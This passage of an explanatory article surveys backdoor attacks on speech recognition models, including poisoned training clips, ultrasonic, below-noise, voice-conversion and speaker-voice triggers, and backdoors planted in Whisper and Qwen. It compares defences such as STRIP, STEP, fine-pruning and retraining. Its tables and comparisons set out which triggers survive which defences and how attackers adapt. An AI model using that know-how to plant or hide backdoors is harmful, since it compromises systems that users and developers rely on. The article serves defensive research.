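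This defence also worked well against a whistle, reducing the attack success rate to 1.2%. The rate was still 22.1% with a bark and 20.8% with music, because the defence missed between 70 and 140 poisoned clips. When the clap was at half its full volume, five times as loud as before, the defence failed, removing only one poisoned clip. The loud clap probably made the poisoned clips sound so alike that they formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label. A quieter clap did not help the attacker.

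Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar defence against their below-noise trigger, clustering recordings by features such as MFCCs, but did not test it. The defence relies on poisoned recordings having false labels. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned recording of "off" is correctly labelled and belongs with the other recordings of "off", so comparing labels within a cluster would not expose it.

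### Repairing a finished model

A developer who has only the model can first check whether it contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, calculates the smallest change that would make the model assign inputs to each label. If one label needs an unusually small change, it may be the attacker's target. The method flags a model when its anomaly index exceeds 2. Zhang and colleagues' backdoored models scored 1.40 and 1.59, so neither was flagged. The researchers argue that Neural Cleanse can more easily reconstruct triggers inserted directly into the audio, including the mimicry trigger of Shi and colleagues.

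Fine-pruning repairs the model without first checking for poisoning. The defender removes the neurons that clean speech hardly activates, assuming that the backdoor uses them, and then briefly trains the remaining network on clean data. Shi and colleagues found in 2022 that no level of pruning removed their backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported the same for the below-noise trigger, although they describe removing the most active neurons first, the reverse of the usual procedure.

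These failures probably happen because the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition. Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, removed neurons one at a time from a backdoored model and measured the effect on clean and triggered recordings. Some neurons served only the backdoor, but others served both tasks, so removing the shared ones damages both.

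Zhou and colleagues also noticed that the neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have larger gradients on clean recordings, meaning that small changes to their weights affect the loss more. They therefore fine-tuned the model on clean data with a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (size of the gradient)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step approximates the penalty's effect by combining two ordinary gradients, one at the current weights and one a short distance away, because calculating it exactly would take too long. This roughly doubles the computation per step. The table compares this method with fine-pruning on ten command words. Both methods used clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the benign accuracy, in percent.

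| Network and trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ultrasonic tone | 100.0 / 93.7 | 7.8 / 28.7 | 0.2 / 90.5 |
| ResNet, ambient sound (DABA) | 99.3 / 99.9 | 0.5 / 21.5 | 9.4 / 89.2 |
| ResNet, optimised trigger (FlowMur) | 62.6 / 93.9 | 86.2 / 29.6 | 20.1 / 91.3 |
| LSTM, ultrasonic tone | 100.0 / 94.4 | 97.2 / 51.4 | 1.9 / 89.9 |
| LSTM, ambient sound (DABA) | 99.3 / 99.3 | 98.2 / 84.0 | 9.1 / 88.0 |
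| LSTM, optimised trigger (FlowMur) | 75.6 / 92.4 | 34.3 / 62.2 | 33.1 / 86.5 |

Fine-pruning left the backdoor in place, ruined the model, or did both. Fine-tuning without the penalty preserved accuracy but left the ultrasonic tone's attack success rate at 100%. Adding the penalty lowered that rate, but it worked less well against FlowMur. On a ResNet trained on thirty words, FlowMur's attack success rate was 41.3% before the repair and 42.4% after.

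The repair lowers accuracy only modestly on these networks. In the ultrasonic case, the ResNet lost three points, or less than one point when the defender had twice as much clean data. A small convolutional network, however, lost almost 13 points, and the ultrasonic attack still succeeded 23% of the time. The effect on accuracy for DABA is hard to judge because the undefended accuracy of over 99% is strangely high. With thirty words, the undefended accuracy was about 80%, and the repair raised it.

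In a training set that covers ten words and is the size of the one Koffas and colleagues used, 5% is about 680 recordings. A small company could collect that many itself, which would also be the surest way to know they are clean.

### What it takes to remove FAB

The FAB backdoor is harder to remove because it sits in a foundation model and scrambles the features that later tasks depend on. Yun and colleagues tried fine-pruning and a defence that deletes a fixed share of each incoming recording's frames to try to disrupt the trigger. The table gives the word error rate in percent, without and with the siren.

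| Share removed | Pruned neurons, no siren | Pruned neurons, siren | Deleted frames, no siren | Deleted frames, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4 | 98.4 | 11.4 | 98.1 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 97.2 | 17.8 | 98.6 |
| 40% | 17.9 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 99.7 |
| 60% | 23.4 | 37.3 | – | – |

Pruning 60% of the neurons weakened the attack considerably but doubled the ordinary error rate. The siren still caused far more errors than it does in a clean model. Deleting frames made things worse, because a siren lasts for many frames and much of it remains, while the missing frames make the words harder to recognise.

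Training the whole model for a long time worked much better. Yun and colleagues normally adapted the foundation model to transcription with 10 hours of labelled speech and 25,000 updates. For the defence, they used up to 100 hours and 80,000 updates, each based on four batches of data instead of one. These changes multiply the training time by 12.8. With 80 hours of speech or more, the word error rate under attack fell below 20%.

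The attacker can respond by using more speech to plant the backdoor. When Yun and colleagues doubled the amount to about 200 hours, the attack recovered some of its strength against developers with up to 60 hours of labelled speech, but it still failed against those with more.

A company building an English transcription service can probably afford this defence. Public collections such as LibriSpeech contain enough transcribed speech, so the company would mainly pay for computing time. For a language without such a collection, somebody has to transcribe the recordings. At four hours of work per hour of speech, transcribing 80 hours would take 320 hours. Yun and colleagues tested the defence only on transcription and point out that other tasks rarely have so much labelled data. Developers also choose foundation models to avoid long training, but this defence would require it without their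 knowing whether their copy contains a backdoor.

Other backdoors are much easier to remove. Further training on clean speech almost eliminated the one that Krčo and colleagues planted in Whisper-medium, so one successful repair is weak evidence that the same method will work against a different attack.

### Checking each recording

A defender who can't change the model can still test its inputs. *STRIP* (2019) introduced a method for images that mixes each incoming picture with many clean ones. A normal picture becomes hard to classify when another is laid over it. If the picture contains a trigger that works on any input, the model keeps giving the attacker's label.

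The method measures the model's uncertainty with entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. Suppose a speech model knows ten words. If a trigger always wins, one word gets a probability of 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If the model hesitates equally between two words, the entropy is 1 bit. If all ten are equally likely, it reaches its maximum, log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The defender calculates H for each mixture and averages the results, usually over 100 mixtures.

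In practice, clean inputs have entropy well below the maximum. For one set of small colour photographs, the average was 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30. A defender who accepts false alarms on 1% of clean pictures would set the threshold at about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or 0.27 bits, and flag anything below it. Setting the threshold requires only clean pictures. In that test, no triggered pictures exceeded it.

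*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) applied the same test to spoken digits, with random noise as the trigger. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it missed 4.1% of triggered recordings on one network and 4.7% on another. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it missed 9.9% and 9.4%. Clean recordings also often scored close to 0 bits, which left less room for a threshold between them and triggered recordings. On the first network, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was only 0.036 bits.

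Mixing may also destroy a faint trigger. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that clean recordings and recordings with their below-noise trigger had similar entropies, so STRIP could not tell them apart. They show only one example, on a ResNet, and wrongly describe high entropy as the warning sign, whereas STRIP flags low entropy.

#### STEP's two tests

Wang and colleagues designed STEP, published in March 2026, for triggers that stop working when the audio is mixed with another recording. A backdoor triggered by a room's echo, for instance, may fail when the second recording covers the echo. Slight distortion often disables such triggers too.

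STEP tests each recording in two ways. It mixes the recording with clean speech at three strengths, five times each, and measures how often the model's answer changes. It then applies 11 mild distortions, such as added noise, simulated echoes, low-pass filtering and a change of speed, and notes which ones change the answer. For a clean recording, the answer should change often in the first test and rarely in the second. An answer that rarely changes under mixing, or changes easily under mild distortion, suggests a trigger.

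For each test, software trained only on clean recordings scores how unusual the result is. STEP then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean speech. For example, variances of 0.01 and 0.04 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The defender needs some clean recordings and the model's answers, but not the probabilities that STRIP uses, the training data, the model's weights or any knowledge of the trigger. Each check takes 26 extra queries. A company running its own model can process them together, but a customer who pays a speech service per query would pay for all 26.

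#### How well STEP detects triggers

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on a model that identifies 251 speakers. The table gives each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it misses triggered recordings as often as it wrongly flags clean ones.

| Trigger | STEP (%) | STRIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sound | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.06 | 0.52 |
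| Audible tone | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Raised pitch and short signal | 8.47 | 14.51 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 6.78 | 29.67 |
| Musical effect (JingleBack) | 8.13 | 18.97 |
| Room echo (TrojanRoom) | 7.53 | 30.19 |
| Average | 4.54 | 13.54 |

STRIP and STEP both detected everyday sounds and tones almost perfectly. These triggers are strong and separate from the voice, so they survive mixing. The "ultrasonic" result needs some caution because the original recordings had a sampling rate of 16 kHz. STEP does better on triggers that change the voice or the echo. For emotion triggers, mixing alone gave an equal error rate of 45%, little better than guessing, while the distortions alone gave 6.6%. The comparison somewhat favours STEP, since STRIP used only ten mixtures per recording.

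These rates may overstate how well both methods work, because the threshold that balances the two errors differs between triggers. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and has to choose one threshold beforehand. Wang and colleagues explain how to set it from clean recordings, but they don't report how many triggered recordings that threshold would detect for these seven attacks.

False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. At the average rate of 4.54%, a system that receives 1,000 clean recordings for every triggered one would raise about 45 false alarms per attack. At the 0.31% rate for everyday sounds, it would raise about three.

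STEP did almost as well on command words with the same type of network, but its average equal error rate rose to 10.6% on a convolutional network and 11.7% on a recurrent one. Most experiments with everyday sounds and ultrasonic tones have used those two types of network.

Wang and colleagues played 180 triggered recordings over the air to three phones in a meeting room. The trigger was an everyday sound, a tone or a room echo. The attack worked on about 175 of the recordings, and STEP detected every one. They do not report how often STEP flagged clean speech replayed in the same room, which matters because playback itself distorts a recording.

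STEP does not yet work on transcription, where the output is a whole sentence and a small distortion can change one word even when no trigger is present. Wang and colleagues did not test STEP against triggers designed to evade it, but they argue that a trigger strong enough to survive distortion will usually also dominate a mixture, so a trigger that evades one test becomes vulnerable to the other.

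The below-noise trigger may be an exception. Zhang and colleagues reported that it escaped STRIP, but its attack success rate stayed above 96% after they reduced the audio's precision or smoothed it with a median filter. STEP's distortions are different and may be harsher, so only a direct test would show whether the trigger is an exception.

### What each defence assumes about the trigger

Some of the limits in the last column come from experiments, and others follow from how the defence works.

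| Defence | Assumption | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The trigger makes poisoned clips stand out from the genuine clips with the same label | A quiet clap in most of the clips with one label |
| Clustering without labels | The trigger is too weak to make poisoned clips sound alike, and their labels are false | A loud clap; clean-label poisoning |
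| Neural Cleanse | A small change to the input can imitate the trigger | Below-noise trigger |
| Fine-pruning | The trigger activates neurons that speech hardly uses | Backdoors that share neurons with speech recognition |
| Gradient penalty | The neurons that respond to the trigger have large gradients on clean speech | FlowMur, in some tests |
| Long training | The model forgets the trigger after enough clean speech | FAB, when the developer has too little labelled speech |
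| Frame deletion | Losing a few frames harms the trigger more than the words | A siren |
| STRIP | The trigger outweighs any speech mixed with it | Changes to the voice or echo; probably below-noise triggers |
| STEP | The trigger is unusually robust to mixing or unusually fragile under distortion | A trigger that behaves like ordinary speech in both tests |

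## Will better defences make these triggers useless?

Resampling removes a 21 kHz tone at almost no cost, and the best detectors flag everyday sounds nearly every time. Results like these suggest that audio triggers may be a passing problem. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The trigger is separable from the speech by its frequency, its timing or its source.
2. A defence can therefore remove or detect the trigger at a tolerable cost.
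3. The systems at risk use that defence.
4. The attacker can't change the trigger so that it survives.

The table tests these premises on four triggers.

| Trigger | Separable from speech? | Tolerable cost? | Defence in use? | Can the attacker change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ultrasonic tone | Yes, by frequency | Yes, almost free at 16 kHz | Often, though seldom for security | Yes, by using audible frequencies |
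| Below-noise signal | Barely | Unknown | None that tests show to work | Little need to |
| Sound beside speech | Yes, by timing | Usually, with some extra errors | Yes, but rarely with the safest settings | Yes, by playing it during the speech |
| Sound beneath speech | Only in part | Yes for detection, often no for removal | Little sign of it | Yes, by altering the speech itself |

### Separating the trigger from the speech

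Xin and Lv, who proposed masking in 2024, explicitly assumed that triggers can be separated from speech. They treated triggers as noise, typically at frequencies outside the speech bands, and expected attackers to prefer those frequencies because triggers there are harder to notice. A 21 kHz tone fits this description, but rain and birdsong do not. Their mask removed random noise only by destroying much of the speech.

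Bartolini and colleagues cite a survey that makes the same assumption about timing. It recommends voice activity detection because attackers usually put triggers where they interfere least with the words. This is true of a horn before a command, which Bartolini and colleagues' detector usually removed, but not of a horn during the command.

A trigger sound beneath speech is hard to separate from it but easy to detect. STRIP and STEP can work even when the two can't be separated, because they test how the model's answer responds to changes in the input and don't need to locate the trigger. However, the user has to repeat a rejected command, and neither detector has been shown to work on transcription.

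Wang and colleagues also tested NEO, a detector that does depend on separation. It covers random 100-millisecond stretches of a recording with noise and checks whether the model's answer changes. NEO did no better than guessing on any of the seven triggers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to triggers that alter the whole recording, because covering one stretch leaves the rest of the trigger intact.

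The below-noise trigger overlaps with speech in both time and frequency, so a defence can only distinguish it by its source, which is a loudspeaker instead of a mouth. According to *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), liveness detection, which checks that a sound comes from a live person, should resist the paper's own attack fairly well, but its false alarms would annoy users. Liveness detection is harder when a loudspeaker plays a faint trigger while a real person talks, because the recording contains live speech. For now, this trigger's main weakness is that it works less reliably in a real room than in a file.

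### From published defence to working product

A defence protects a product only if someone has installed it and chosen suitable settings. Voice activity detection is already common, and *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks* lists mobile calls, internet calls and voice-controlled systems among the places it is used. But engineers usually add it to save computation, and a company that has never heard of audio backdoors has no reason to accept the extra transcription errors that come with the safer settings.

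Detectors that check each recording are further from everyday use. Wang and colleagues describe backdoor defences for audio as "still in their infancy", and methods designed for images can fail on audio for simple reasons. SCALE-UP, for example, amplifies an input and flags it if the model's prediction stays the same. It did no better than guessing on speaker identification because the model adjusted every recording to a standard level, which cancelled the amplification. On a speaker verification system without that adjustment, it ranked triggered recordings as more suspicious than clean ones more than 98% of the time.

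Wider use can matter more than a better detector. Suppose a share a of products use a defence that stops a share e of attacks. If the attacker can't tell which products have it, the share of otherwise successful attacks that still work is

1 − a × e

If 40% of speech products used a defence that stops 95% of attacks, 62% of attacks would still work. Improving the defence to stop 99% would lower this only to about 60%, but doubling the number of products that use the original defence would lower it to 24%. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has published a survey of how many speech products check for backdoors.

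### When an attacker can adapt

*SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, distinguishes between attackers who know nothing about a defence and adaptive attackers, who know its type and settings and adapt their attack to it. Any useful defence must stop the first kind, and a strong one also stops the second. Most tests of audio backdoor defences use triggers that researchers designed without that defence in mind, so they only show whether it stops the first kind. STEP, too, has not yet been tested against a trigger designed to evade it.

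The survey discusses adversarial examples, which an attacker can redesign for every attempt. A backdoor's trigger is harder to change because the model has already learned it. If the owner of a voice-controlled lock later adds a filter that removes the trigger, the attacker has to plant a new backdoor. To avoid this, the attacker must guess during training which defences the finished product will have. The fourth premise is therefore often true of existing backdoors but much less plausible for future ones.

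The easiest changes for an attacker still use an added sound as the trigger. The attacker can replace the ultrasonic tone with birdsong, or train the model to respond to a horn during the command instead of after it. A more thorough change is to use a trigger that adds no sound.

### Making the speech itself the trigger

If the trigger is a change to the speech, a filter has no separate sound to turn down, because the same parts of the recording carry both the words and the trigger.

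A defender who knew exactly how a trigger changes a recording could reverse the change, but a real defender doesn't know this. Xiong and colleagues reversed their own trigger, which delays some frequencies more than others. After they applied the opposite delay, only 0.1% of triggered recordings received the target label. Random filters of the same general type left the attack success rate at 99.7% on the same network.

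Loud background music didn't stop the attack either. The model correctly identified only 28.7% of ordinary recordings, but the attack success rate was still 97.0%. Because the trigger still works when mixed with other sound, detectors that mix recordings, such as STRIP or STEP, might catch it, but Xiong and colleagues tested neither.

#### A converted voice

In *Fake the Real* (2023), Ye, Mao and colleagues also used converted voices as a trigger, altering and mislabelling 1% of the training data. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on two networks that recognise commands and two that identify speakers, and accuracy on clean audio fell by less than one percentage point. Ten listeners each compared ten converted clips with the originals and found nothing abnormal.

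Ye and colleagues tested only one defence, further training on clean speech. It roughly halved the attack success rate on a command recogniser but had little effect on a speaker identification model, even after 20 passes through the data. They suggest that a model built to recognise voices links the false voice to the target label especially firmly.

Ye and colleagues also found that the backdoor still worked when they converted recordings using a different sentence from the same target speaker, with success rates between 92% and 100%. But that speaker's real recordings never activated it. The model had apparently learned something that distinguishes converted speech from the real voice, perhaps traces left by the software. A detector for synthetic speech might defend against the attack by finding the same traces, though Ye and colleagues did not try one.

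Research on such triggers has continued. In 2026, Huang and colleagues studied how to plant several backdoors based on timbre in one model.

#### Slow changes in loudness or frequency

*Modulation-Based Backdoors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used slow, regular changes that run through the whole recording. One version makes the voice gradually louder and quieter. Lin and colleagues had found that a constant change in volume hardly worked as a trigger, but a rising and falling pattern remains after a model adjusts the recording to a standard level.

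The second version is meant to vary the frequency, but the paper also says it works by multiplying the waveform by a slow wave, which would mainly change the loudness. If so, the two triggers are more alike than their names suggest.

Cai and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and tested four speaker recognition models on two datasets. The attack success rate was between 94.8% and 98.0% for the loudness trigger and between 97.1% and 99.2% for the frequency trigger. Accuracy on clean audio fell by at most 1.84 points. Thirty volunteers rated 96.6% of the loudness clips and 90.6% of the frequency clips as natural.

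Three defences had limited success. Fine-tuning on clean data equal to 10% of the training set left both attack success rates above 55%. Pruning reduced attack success and accuracy on clean recordings by nearly the same amount. STRIP could not separate triggered recordings from clean ones.

When Xiong and colleagues later repeated the loudness attack with the same poisoning rate and range of loudness, its success rate averaged 83.6% over the six combinations of model and dataset that both groups tested, compared with 96.1% in the original. The lowest rate in the repeat was 61.3%. Their clean models were also much less accurate on one of the datasets, so the training must have differed and the comparison isn't exact.

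Neither group tested automatic gain control, which continually evens out a recording's loudness and might flatten the pattern the model has learned.

#### One person's voice

Krčo and colleagues' backdoor responds to one person's normal voice, so it works on unaltered recordings. Speech models keep information about who is speaking even when their only task is transcription. Using features from the last encoder layer of the backdoored Whisper-medium, a simple classifier could distinguish the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy. To block this trigger, a filter would have to remove what makes the person's voice recognisable while leaving the words clear.

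Krčo and colleagues first trained the model to tell speakers apart and then linked one voice to the attacker's output. This preparation mattered most for a subtle attack that adds or removes a "not" in the transcript. With it, the attack changed the meaning of 35.0% of suitable recordings of the target speaker, compared with 12.6% without it. But the attack also raised the word error rate on the FLEURS benchmark from 6.7% to 19.7%, which a developer comparing models could easily notice.

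They also trained the backdoored models further on clean speech. The table gives the success rate of the fixed-phrase attack in percent. VoxPopuli contains speeches from the European Parliament, and VoxCeleb contains recordings of celebrities.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
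| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

In Qwen, unlike in Whisper, only recordings that included the target's voice removed the backdoor for both people. A developer unaware of the attack can't know whose voice to include.

The other defence was to disguise the voice before the model receives it. One method alters the voice's characteristic frequencies but keeps its rhythm and intonation, and it lowered the attack success rate to between 3.4% and 12.9%. A second method transcribes the speech and generates it again in a different voice, which almost eliminated the attack. Krčo and colleagues then adapted the attack by adding disguised recordings of the target to the training data. This raised the success rate to between 74.0% and 99.1% against the first method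 and between 52.6% and 90.5% against the second.

The result for the second method is surprising because a newly generated voice should contain little of the original speaker. The model may have learned to respond to the generated voice itself. If so, the backdoor would activate for everyone whose speech passes through the same software, and users would soon notice. Testing the model on other people's disguised recordings would show whether this happens, but Krčo and colleagues report no such test.

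### What attackers lose by changing the trigger

All these triggers survive ordinary filters, but they give up some of the convenience of rain or a whistle.

| Trigger | Needed to plant the backdoor | Needed to activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sound | Some poisoned recordings | A loudspeaker nearby, or the sound occurring by chance |
| Converted voice | Poisoned recordings and conversion software | The software and control of the recording |
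| Slow change in loudness or frequency | Some poisoned recordings | Control of the recording |
| One person's voice | Control of the model's fine-tuning and about two minutes of that person's speech | Nothing, but the person has to speak |

The attacker's biggest limitation is that a loudspeaker in the room can only add sound. It can't change a bystander's voice into another person's or make the bystander's speech fade in and out. Cai and colleagues report average attack success rates of 81% and 83% over the air, but they played complete altered recordings through a computer speaker. Xiong and colleagues did the same from a phone a metre from the microphone and achieved 96.5%, 99.0% and 78.0% on three models. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker could change somebody else's live command.

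Having to control the recording is not much of a limitation when the attacker is the one speaking. Cai and colleagues describe a scenario in which an outsider wants a bank's system to accept their voice as a customer's. The outsider provides the recording, so they can alter it first. Liveness detection might stop someone who plays the altered recording to a microphone, but not necessarily someone who can send a file directly.

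Attackers also have to keep the speech sounding natural. When Cai and colleagues reduced the range of the loudness changes by more than half, the attack success rate fell from about 95–97% to 83–89%. Xiong and colleagues used software to rate the quality of clips with several different triggers on a five-point scale. The software rated 94.7% of clips with the loudness trigger above 3, but none of those with the raised-pitch trigger, although the pitch attack succeeded almost every time.

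The work needed to set up these attacks is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2023, Ye and colleagues used a ready-made voice conversion model instead of training their own, although *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* still objected in 2024 that an attacker who uses voice conversion must first train a model.

The speaker-activated backdoor requires the most control beforehand. An attacker who only uploads clips to a public collection can't carry out the training that Krčo and colleagues used. Even an attacker who controls the training can't choose when the victim speaks, and has to hope that nobody trains the model further. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) concludes that people who use someone else's speech model without modifying it are the most exposed.

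*SoK* counts a defence as strong if it greatly increases the resources an attacker needs. By that standard, a defence achieves a lot if it forces an attacker to take over a company's fine-tuning, even though an attack remains possible. Merely making the attacker switch from a whistle to a change in loudness achieves less, at least if the attacker already controls the recording.

### One trigger, one class or all audio backdoors

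The argument can support three different conclusions, and each needs a different version of the fourth premise.

An attacker can't change a backdoor already in the model, so a defence that blocks its trigger makes that trigger useless. The 21 kHz tone stops working wherever the system properly converts its audio to 16 kHz, but it can still work in systems that need higher frequencies.

A defence makes a whole class of triggers useless only if it still works when the attacker picks another trigger from that class. For audible sounds added to speech, this is plausible in systems that choose from a short list of answers and run a detector such as STEP. Moving the sound or replacing rain with a siren shouldn't help the attacker much, because the detector doesn't depend on the sound's position or type. But the detector's error rates are higher on some command recognisers, and a voice activity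 detector alone would not be enough. If the class includes every added sound, the below-noise trigger is a serious gap.

The evidence suggests that better defences won't make audio backdoors useless in general, because they would have to cover every property of sound that a model can learn. A speaker recognition system needs the differences between voices, so a filter that removed them all would stop the system from working. A transcription system could discard more, but Krčo and colleagues' adaptive attack worked even after software had replaced the voice.

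Defences that don't depend on the kind of trigger are more likely to work. A developer who collects their own training data and starts from a trustworthy model gives the attacker no opportunity to plant any of these backdoors. Cleaning a suspect model afterwards is less reliable. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned one of their backdoored models for 50 passes over clean data equal in size to 5% of the training set, and the attack success rate barely changed.
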